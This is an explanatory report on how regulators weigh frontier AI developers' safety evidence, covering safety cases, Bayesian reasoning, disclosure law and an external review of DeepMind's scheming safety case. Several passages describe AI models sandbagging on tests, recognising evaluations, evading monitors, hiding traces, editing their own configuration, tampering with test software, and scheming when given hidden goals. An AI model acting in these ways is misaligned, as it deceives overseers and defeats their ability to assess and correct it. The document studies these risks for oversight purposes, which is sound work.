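# How regulators interpret an AI developer's safety evidence under incomplete information

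## What a regulator receives and what it cannot see

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, test new models before release for abilities that could cause mass harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks on their own. The developer then tells the public, and increasingly a government, what it found and why it considers the release safe. Here, "regulator" means any public body that must judge such a claim, whether or not it can block the release. A regulator works mostly from what the developer provides. It did not train the model and usually did not run the tests.

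In a hypothetical case, a developer tests whether a new model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The developer reports that the model could not do this in any test and asks to release it. The model may really lack the ability. But the regulator would receive the same report if the testers had not tried hard enough to elicit the ability, if the model had refused to answer questions it could have answered, or if the developer had left out other tests in which the model succeeded. Each of these four possibilities is an interpretation, meaning an account of the system or the developer that would explain the evidence the regulator sees.

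### The safety case

Ideally the developer's report would take the form of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives nearly the same definition and adds that the argument must be "defensible". The practice comes from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where developers used to show safety by following fixed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s prompted critics to object that following rules did not push anyone to assess the whole system.

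The top-level claim of a safety case is about outcomes. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, it is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument for this claim is a hierarchy of smaller claims that together imply it. Their sketch uses an "inability argument", which is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it does not cross certain capability red lines. Evidence supports each of the smaller claims. It might include test results with the methods and scripts behind them, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack the system to find its weaknesses), and a forecast of how much later improvements could add to the model's abilities. Buhl and colleagues also list the scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and with what safeguards.

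The invented developer is making an inability argument. Failed tests alone cannot yield a figure like one in ten million. The developer also has to explain why these tests cover the routes to harm that matter, and why a model that fails them in a laboratory would still fail a year later when used by a determined person with better tools. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case with this structure would be good enough even for near-term systems.

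The developer writes the safety case. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to whoever decides, such as the company's board or a regulator. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. The system is assumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the most about it. Critics argue that safety cases can create false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners believe it does.

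A regulator in late 2026 should expect to receive an incomplete safety case. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The document concerns training rather than release, but if a leading developer still regards full safety cases as a goal, gaps in a submission are weak evidence of bad faith.

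### What stays with the developer

Private information is what the developer knows but the regulator cannot observe. The clearest example is a test that the developer ran but did not report. If the submission in the invented case describes twelve failed tests, the regulator cannot directly check whether the developer left out a thirteenth.

A regulator can see a developer's test results more easily than the effort behind them. A model's score depends on the tools, repeated attempts, extra training on the task, and time that testers gave it. A low score after a cursory afternoon of testing looks the same on paper as a low score after three months of trying. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) shows that further work can change the conclusion. The company had earlier judged that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, at which a model can find and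 exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. After gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations, it concluded that Astra did reach that level. A developer that stopped at the earlier stage could have accurately reported a less alarming result.

Scoring also involves choices, which can look like technical details. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from Astra's system card, the document that a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards. Astra is trained to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a capability test doesn't show whether it could do the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model was able to do the task but declined. That choice errs toward overstating the danger. If the invented developer had made the opposite choice, a highly capable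 model that refused every question would have "failed every test".

OpenAI's September guidelines provide for internal disagreement, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. A second team member looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. Auditors are to have enough access to check the argument. A regulator that saw only the final case would not know how long the dissent was or whether a veto was close.

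Commercial pressure and the real reasons for a decision are the most private information, since the people who made the decision may not agree on them. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and that its chief executive committed the company to embedding outside evaluators a few days later. Good faith, commercial judgment or outside pressure, or all three together, could explain either decision. A regulator normally gets the developer's stated rationale for a result, a decision or its reading of a commitment, and that rationale may differ from the real reason.

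### Bayes' rule and the developer's type

Probability theory has a standard way of saying how far a piece of evidence should move someone between two interpretations. In its odds form, Bayes' rule reads:

> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how much more probable one interpretation was than the other before the evidence came in, and the posterior odds express the same thing afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under the first interpretation than under the second. Suppose the regulator starts out thinking it four times as probable that the model lacks the dangerous ability as that it has it. A model without the ability is certain to fail every test. A model with the ability would still fail them all half the time, because the tests might miss it. Then:

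> Likelihood ratio of the clean report: 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2
>
> Posterior odds that the model lacks the ability: 4 × 2 = 8 to 1

The regulator's confidence rises from 80% to about 89%. The gain is modest because of the 0.5, even though every result in the report was reassuring.

The 0.5 comes largely from the regulator's ignorance about the developer. Game theorists use the word type for a hidden characteristic of one party that another party wants to learn. Suppose developers are either careful or careless. A careful developer's tests would miss a real ability one time in ten, and a careless developer's nine times in ten. If the regulator thinks the two types are equally probable, the average chance of a miss is one half. If it knew the developer was careful, the likelihood ratio would be 10 and the posterior odds 40 to 1. If it knew the developer was careless, the ratio would be about 1.1, and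 the odds would rise only from 4 to 1 to about 4.4 to 1. The same report therefore deserves very different weight depending on the developer's type. These figures are made up, and a real regulator would struggle to defend any of them, but the weight would still depend on type if the figures were different.

The regulator often cannot learn from the submission whether a developer is careful or careless. Suppose a company writes in its covering letter that safety is its first priority. Both types of developer would write that, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the prior odds do not change. This holds even if the letter is sincere, because the other type would have sent it too. With the numbers above, a careful developer would produce a clean test report 82% of the time and a careless developer 98% of the time, so a clean report is slight evidence of carelessness. To learn about type, the regulator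 needs something that careful and careless developers would do, or disclose, at different rates.

### How evidence reaches regulators now

Regulators therefore depend heavily on what the law can make a developer disclose. In California the main instrument is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, a duty at the centre of the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. With each new model they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also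 send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days.

In California, the invented developer would not need approval to release its model under SB 53. It would write its own summaries and could publish them at the same time as the model. The law does not require a list of every test, and it allows redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Whether a statement was made in good faith depends on what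 the developer knew, which is private information. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation.

The whistleblower provision is the one most likely to reveal disagreement within the developer. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the law. The developer may not retaliate against them for doing so.

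California is still working out how to use this evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the state as just beginning implementation, with basic matters such as the level of detail in the frameworks still unsettled. The first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, which also centre on transparency (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A draft federal bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), nobody has formally introduced it.

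Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Article 91, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires developers to draw up, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer risks a fine if it withholds an answer or sends an incomplete or misleading one. This discourages developers from hiding a test, at least once the Commission has asked about it.

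Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or to investigate risks on a European scale. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, also provides for a "structured dialogue" beforehand about the developer's internal testing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, from July 2026, allows the Commission to demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have, including the model's weights (the numbers set during training). The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Because the Commission can use this access to test the model harder than the original testers did, it can largely determine how hard they tried. It can learn much less about motives, because no one can read them from a model's weights.

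Article 93 covers correction. The law-firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor (2026) describes powers to require corrective or risk-reducing measures and to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None of the three articles routinely requires approval before a model is released. In urgent cases, however, the July rules let the Commission keep a model off the market if it finds a risk of serious damage and, on first examination, a breach of the Act.

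These powers still leave developers much discretion over what counts as relevant. Most enforcement relies on a voluntary code of practice, and Martino Lena objects that the code specifies the stages at which developers must disclose information but doesn't define what they must disclose. Developers can use one document for both legal systems. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the European code.

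At the federal level, the US relies on promises from AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) reported as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced that each company would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

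None of the dated commitments requires a company to give its auditor's findings to the government. The companies choose and hire these auditors themselves, whereas in Europe the Commission appoints the experts and must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The accord's controls may also miss the invented case. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A model can explain how to make a pathogen without accessing any system unexpectedly.

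A separate executive order may prove more useful to a regulator in that position. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported in June that the order asks developers to give the government a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month is enough to rerun the developer's tests, but finding an ability the developer missed could take longer, depending on the model and how many skilled testers the government can assign.

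## Weighing the interpretations that fit the same test results

The hypothetical developer claims that its model cannot guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. A regulator has to establish what that claim means before weighing the tests in which the model failed to do so. "Cannot" might mean only that the model, with its refusals in place, did not do it in the developer's laboratory. It might also mean that nobody could get the model to do it, even someone who removed the refusals, connected it to search tools and kept trying for six months. The model's failures in testing are much more relevant to the first meaning than to the second. To be precise enough to check, the claim has to specify the version of the model, the tools and safeguards around it, the kind of user, the harm, and how long the claim should hold.

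The regulator then lists every explanation that fits the result. The model may lack the capability, the developer may have tested it too weakly, or the model may have underperformed. A model can underperform by refusing questions it could have answered, or by sandbagging, which means deliberately holding back, for example because it has recognised the test. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Google's Gemini models sometimes identify a simulated scenario as an evaluation, and usually act more safely when they do. Those scenarios measured misbehaviour rather than skill, so the findings don't show that a model hides what it can do when it recognises a test.

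Assume for now that the developer reported every test, which rules out selective disclosure.

### The invented case in numbers

For each interpretation, the regulator needs a prior probability and an estimate of how often it would produce a clean report, in which the model fails every test. A model without the capability would nearly always fail them all, but a lucky guess or a marking error could produce a pass, so its chance of a clean report is 0.95. A capable model facing weak tests would still pass at least one fairly often, so its chance is 0.60. A capable model that refuses or holds back would do so most of the time but not always, so its chance is 0.80. The regulator multiplies each prior by the matching chance, then divides each product by the sum of the products.

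| Interpretation | Prior | Chance of failing every test | Product | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lacks the capability | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 | 0.77 |
| Tested too weakly | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.14 |
| Underperformed | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.865 | 1.00 |

The clean report raises the regulator's probability that the model lacks the capability from 70% to 77%. The increase is smaller than a long list of failed tests might suggest, because a model that has the capability would have produced the same list about two-thirds of the time (0.200 ÷ 0.30). The likelihood ratio for "lacks the capability" against the other interpretations is therefore 0.95 ÷ 0.67, or about 1.4. The probability of underperformance barely changes, from 0.10 to 0.09, because a model that holds back produces nearly the same report as one that lacks the capability.

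These inputs are all invented, and a real regulator would have to defend each one, so it should check how much the answer depends on them. If the prior for "lacks the capability" ranges from 0.5 to 0.9, with weak testing always twice as probable as underperformance, the posterior ranges from 0.59 to 0.93. Two officials who started at opposite ends of that range, 40 points apart, would still be 34 points apart after reading the same submission. The quality of the tests matters less, at least over a plausible range. Lowering the chance that weak tests miss a real capability from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the posterior to 0.83, and raising it to 0.9 lowers the posterior to 0.72. Most of the argument should therefore be about the prior, which should rest on evidence from outside the submission, such as how comparable models did when other people tested them.

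The regulator can also use this arithmetic to work out how searching the tests must be. To get from 70% to 95%, it would need a likelihood ratio of about 8. This means that a capable model, whether or not it was inclined to refuse or hold back, could have no more than about a 12% chance of failing all the tests.

The procedure ends with a search for defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if true, would break a step in a safety case. Some contradict the claim directly, such as a leaked transcript in which the model does the forbidden thing. More often, they undermine the link between the evidence and the claim. If the developer turned out to have tested only the public version of the model, which refuses nearly all questions about pathogens, the 0.80 for underperformance would rise to nearly 1. Other doubts can't be resolved by adjusting the table's three rows. For example, if the developer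 plans to update the model every month, the failed tests describe a model that users will soon no longer have.

### What a run of failures shows

Developers often run many trials, and a large number of failures invites a more statistical argument. Suppose the developer ran 300 trials and the model failed all of them. If the model had a chance p of succeeding at each trial, and the trials were independent, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The bound comes from asking how large p could be before a clean run became a one-in-twenty fluke:

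> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 300 trials produce no successes, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/300, or 1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. If the true rate were higher than 1%, fewer than one in twenty sets of 300 trials would have no successes. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on the prior, so it need not be 95%.

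An upper bound of one per cent may still be high. If users made a million attempts of the same kind, it would be compatible with 10,000 successes. To lower the bound to one in ten million, the developer would need 30 million clean trials. Buhl and colleagues used that figure for the yearly chance of a catastrophe, not for a success rate per attempt, so the comparison is only a rough one. The trials also have to be independent. If a developer asks ten questions thirty times each, its 300 trials provide evidence about only ten questions.

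Even if the trials are perfectly independent, the bound applies only to the same model version, the same tools, the same kinds of prompt and about the same effort as in the test. If the model refused all 300 times, the developer has learned that it rarely answers when someone asks in that way. The bound doesn't limit the success rate for a user who has found a way around the refusals, which could be 90%. Running another 3,000 trials of the same kind would therefore do little for the invented developer. The bound would shrink tenfold or more, but a model that was holding back, or that needed a tool it wasn't given, would keep failing.

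Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how much can depend on the choice of tests. Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven of twelve hard cybersecurity challenges in an older set, where the Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. On a new set of thirteen challenges, which simulate whole attacks from reconnaissance to the final break-in, it solved none from start to finish. The testers made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on its difficulty and the model, and counted one success as a solution. DeepMind took the older set as a warning and the newer set as confirmation that the model was below its critical level for cyberattacks. That reading seems reasonable, and the company kept its safeguards in place anyway. But thirteen challenges is a small sample, and even if they were chosen at random from realistic attacks, which they were not, zero successes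 would be compatible with a model that could solve up to a fifth of such attacks.

### The review of DeepMind's scheming case

Outsiders have tried this kind of weighing on a real safety case, which Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. It addressed the risk of scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Like the invented developer, Phuong and colleagues made an inability argument. They argued that to do severe harm by scheming, a model would need both situational awareness (working out and using the relevant facts about its own deployment) and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. They concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these because it did poorly on eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. In one awareness test, a setting limits how much text the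 model can produce, and the model can finish its task only by noticing the limit and editing its own configuration. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can get through more tickets by breaking the rules, as long as it works out how to avoid the occasional checks.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of the argument by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers had only published documents, which is less than a regulator with legal powers could demand. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the DeepMind authors' confirmation bias. They also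 held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as a research exercise. Both choices make the review harsher than a neutral reading would be.

Their method was Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical engineering. It divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence, and requires a stated reason why each piece of evidence supports the claim above it. Reviewers check the logic, weigh the evidence and look for defeaters (reasons the case might be wrong). The aim is "indefeasible confidence", meaning no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. If any doubts remain, someone has to assess the risk they pose and accept it openly. Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, so the exercise is more a demonstration of the method than a test of it.

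DeepMind's safety case claimed that a model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but its argument covered only harm through scheming. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind also had not said whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees and controls Search, Android and Chrome, or whether the "model" included memory, tools and the software that runs it as an agent. The reviewers noticed many of the problems on a first reading. They say that closer contact with DeepMind would have let them send the case back early and ask for the missing material before spending months on the rest. A regulator could also return an incomplete case early.

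DeepMind had already named ten of the twenty defeaters that the review lists. It accepted that a model might get past oversight by being faster than people, by having more opportunities to do harm, or through some superhuman skill other than stealth, such as writing code that no reviewer can follow. It accepted that companies might watch AI systems less closely than they watch employees, partly to save money. It also conceded that the tests might be too hard or too specific to provide much evidence about real sabotage, that the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy, and that poor elicitation or sandbagging could have lowered the model's scores. The reviewers objected because DeepMind held that the case would stand for the near future despite these doubts, but neither estimated how much risk those doubts carried nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

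The reviewers weighed the test results in terms of likelihood ratios but gave their answers in words, on this scale: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, neutral, disconfirmation.

| Claim | Confirmation |
| --- | --- |
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on those tests | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
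| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The reviewers found moderate support for narrow claims about how the model behaved on DeepMind's tasks, and weak support for the claims that matter in deployment. Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the useful evidence. In one, the model had to cover up its traces, and in the other, it had to get prohibited content past an active monitor. A model with real stealth should have done better at both. Failure at the customer-support task is harder to interpret, since a model that plans badly would fail it too. The awareness tests are also hard to interpret, because a model might understand its situation but lack the persistence to act on that knowledge. The tests mostly examined the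 model by itself in single sessions. In actual use, prompts, stored memory and tools could supply some of the knowledge the model was missing, and a series of individually harmless steps could add up to something harmful that no monitor would flag.

The reviewers gave three reasons for withholding numerical likelihood ratios. The probabilities they would have had to assign were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the real disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results carried over to deployment. No formula for combining numbers would settle those disagreements. The overlap alone could make the evidence look much stronger than it was. Nine of the eleven awareness tests depended on noticing the same thing, that the task was impossible without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests.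 If each test had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, multiplying all eleven together would give about 87, which would look close to decisive, while multiplying three would give 3.4.

### The three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. A counter-case doesn't have to show that harm will happen.

The reviewers argue that the evaluations could not establish inability, however carefully DeepMind ran them. A test records only what a model did, so it cannot distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it and chose not to act. DeepMind used no methods for looking inside the model and no technique to rule out sandbagging. The reviewers add that engineers of systems that can cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method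 can demonstrate such a low probability by testing a system only from the outside. By the 3/n rule, it would take three billion trials without a failure, all representative of real use. This part of the review is hard to answer. The complaint that DeepMind did not prove sandbagging was absent is less fair as a standard, since a regulator that insisted on proof would probably have to reject every inability argument that rests on tests.

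Another counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind's threshold of "top human-level" stealth depended on the premise that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar supervision would need exceptional skill to do so. The reviewers looked for the threat modelling that DeepMind cited in support and found a short paragraph of analogy. They countered with two incidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after bad code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The examples are a little uneven, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own billion-dollar line and both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's argument was about deliberate sabotage. The CrowdStrike outage is still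 enough to refute the premise as worded. The reviewers also pointed to DeepMind's own results, in which models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

The remaining counter-case concerns how the model is tested, updated and overseen. Tests of one version do not cover the next update. The software that runs the tests may have faults, or a model with internal access may have tampered with it. Commercial pressure may weaken oversight after release, and staff may lack the training or culture to notice. Regulators of aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require evidence about the organisation as well as the product, but DeepMind's case contained only evidence about the product. This is perhaps the most practical of the three counter-cases for a regulator, because it can ask for change-control records and staffing plans without waiting for advances in AI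 research.

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply, but its Gemini 3 Pro report, which came out before the review, shows how it has used the argument. DeepMind ran the same kinds of test, and the model solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. DeepMind called the approach nascent and gave no explicit criteria for accepting risk. It still relied on the results to judge severe harm very unlikely, on the grounds that the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. Outside testers had found that the model showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", so DeepMind's judgment depended on that lack of capability. The grade of "weak" for the same inference about Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore matters in practice.

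In April 2026, ten days before the review's date, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gave stealth and situational awareness a formal threshold, a "tracked capability level". A model that reaches it gets periodic assessments of the remaining risk. The framework requires a safety case only for models that reach a higher, "critical" level, and deems a model that reaches neither kind of level acceptable to deploy. Under such a rule, the invented developer, whose model failed every test, would not have to write a safety case. The test results would be enough to permit deployment, and nobody would have to explain why failing the tests shows that the model lacks the capabilities.

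The reviewers had also noted that DeepMind's case addressed whether a model could scheme but not whether it would. Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, tested this at DeepMind a month later by giving Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code, with an opportunity to misbehave. In a realistic setting, the models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes did when the researchers gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act more independently. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, recommend that developers report on means, motive and opportunity together. Of the three, the 2025 safety case had covered mainly means. Developers' reports now also regularly cover sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon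 Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on it in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

None of this solves the problem of time. DeepMind meant its safety case to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors for four months. A small part-time team took three months to review it, without a second round of questions. A regulator working at that pace would finish shortly before the case expired.

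### Putting a number on confidence

A safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no claim, such as that release poses no unacceptable risk, and whoever acts on that claim needs to know how confident to be in it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to this problem a year before the DeepMind review, using an inability argument about cyberattacks. They treat confidence as a degree of belief in the top-level claim, which can be expressed as a probability and is separate from any probability inside the claim. For example, if a forecaster predicts sunshine tomorrow and such forecasts come true 19 times in 20, the 95% measures how reliable the forecasts are and is not part of the prediction itself.

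A developer can therefore choose between a strong claim that readers will believe with modest confidence and a weaker claim that they can believe with more. The hypothetical developer could replace "the model cannot do this" with "the model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts like those we tested". The regulator could be much more confident in the weaker claim, but would then have to ask whether it justifies release.

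Confidence also drains away as an argument gets longer. Barrett, Fox and colleagues took a fragment of the cyber argument with seven parts, all of which had to be true, and combined the confidence in each part in two ways. One method multiplies the probabilities together, which assumes that the parts are independent. The other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from one, which gives a floor whether or not they are independent. Either way, 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in every part:

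> Product: 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95
>
> Sum of doubts: 1 − (7 × 0.007) ≈ 0.95

With 90% confidence in each of the seven parts, which most people would call fairly sure, multiplying the figures gives 48% confidence in all seven together, and adding up the doubts guarantees only 30%. A full safety case has many more than seven parts. According to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone could honestly claim 99.3% confidence in judgments about things like how attackers will behave in the future.

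A longer argument can be stronger if it adds independent evidence. If two lines of evidence each give 90% confidence in the same claim, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. DeepMind's case had two lines of evidence because it needed Gemini to lack only one of the two abilities, but sandbagging would have spoiled both sets of tests at once, so their errors were related. The DeepMind reviewers also argued that a model with either ability could still do severe harm, for instance if someone put the facts it needed into its prompt.

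Someone has to estimate the numbers for the individual parts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried the Delphi method, a procedure for drawing estimates from a panel of experts, with language models in place of the experts. Other people can rerun such a panel and inspect the reasoning, which is an improvement on an unexplained figure from the developer. The estimates can still be wrong, though, because models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistake.

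People who work on safety cases disagree about whether putting numbers on the evidence is worthwhile. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found credible numbers very hard to get but still recommended trying, because doing so shows which doubts matter most and when further work no longer helps much. A year later Barrett led the DeepMind review, which published no ratios. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence said the process made them look at it from different angles, but its outputs "were not directly useful". DeepMind declines to model some risks numerically because, it says, the scenarios are abstract and lack historical data. When it is hard to judge whether a model has reached the critical level, DeepMind uses the category "cannot rule out" and applies safeguards as though the model had reached it. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the established standards for cars and aircraft, which spare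 engineers much of the argument by prescribing how much assurance each level of risk requires.

Using words instead of numbers does not remove the subjectivity, however. Two reviewers who both write "moderate" may have ratios of 2 and 10 in mind without finding out that they differ. A regulator also cannot combine "weak" with a prior. The most useful numbers in the invented case show how little the clean report moved the odds and how much the result depends on the prior. A regulator that publishes 0.77 should therefore publish the range from 0.59 to 0.93 next to it, with the assumptions behind each end. If it would make the same decision at both ends, it does not need to settle the prior.

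## Allowing for results the developer did not show

The hypothetical developer's clean report raised the regulator's confidence to 77%, assuming the developer had reported every test. Without that assumption, the regulator must also allow for tests it was never told about. Economists have studied this problem since around 1980, usually using a salesman and a buyer, or a company and its investors. In the models below, the informed party can stay silent or be vague, but anything it discloses is true. This assumption fits test results backed by logs better than it fits statements in a covering letter.

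### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that under certain conditions a seller gains nothing by withholding information, even if no law requires disclosure. Suppose every developer has a verifiable safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally common, and wants the regulator to think as well of its system as possible. If no developer published its score, the regulator could only assume the average, 50, so every developer above 50 would do better by publishing. The developers still silent would then average 25. Those between 25 and 50 would now gain by publishing, which would lower the silent average to 12.5, and the process would continue until only developers at the very bottom had no reason to publish. Economists call this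 unravelling. At the end of it, the regulator correctly treats silence as the worst possible result.

Milgrom gives a shorter proof, and his examples include a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator. A developer can always disclose everything, so any other report it chooses must leave the regulator with at least as high an opinion as full disclosure would. A regulator that reasons correctly must also be right on average across developers, so if it underrates none of them, it cannot overrate any either. Vagueness therefore doesn't help the developer. For example, a buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may conclude that it does not exceed it by much.

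By this logic, a regulator that saw twelve results would assume that the model had succeeded in a thirteenth test, but only if the regulator knew about that test. Milgrom points out that his proof assumes the buyer can verify even a statement like "I have reported everything I know", and so can detect any concealment. He suggested studying cases where the buyer cannot check how many results the seller has, but did not do so himself.

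### When silence has another explanation

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, explain that in Dye's model nobody can prove they know nothing, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Similarly, a developer that ran a test and hid the result looks the same as one that never ran it.

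How much the regulator should read into silence depends on how many developers run the test. Suppose 30% of systems are bad, the test always reveals which ones, and developers disclose good results and hide bad ones. If a share t of developers run the test, the silent group contains every bad system, which is 30% of the total, and the good systems whose developers did not test:

> Chance that a silent developer's system is bad = 0.3 ÷ [0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − t)]

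| Share of developers that test | Chance that a silent developer's system is bad |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 95% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% |

Only in the last row, where every developer tests, can the regulator conclude from silence that a system is bad. Even if 95% of developers test, one silent developer in ten has a good system that it has not tested. The regulator therefore needs to know how common a test is before it can interpret a missing result, and it can often learn this from what other developers publish. It may also be able to make testing more common. If a law made the test compulsory but left publication voluntary, staying silent would almost amount to admitting a bad result.

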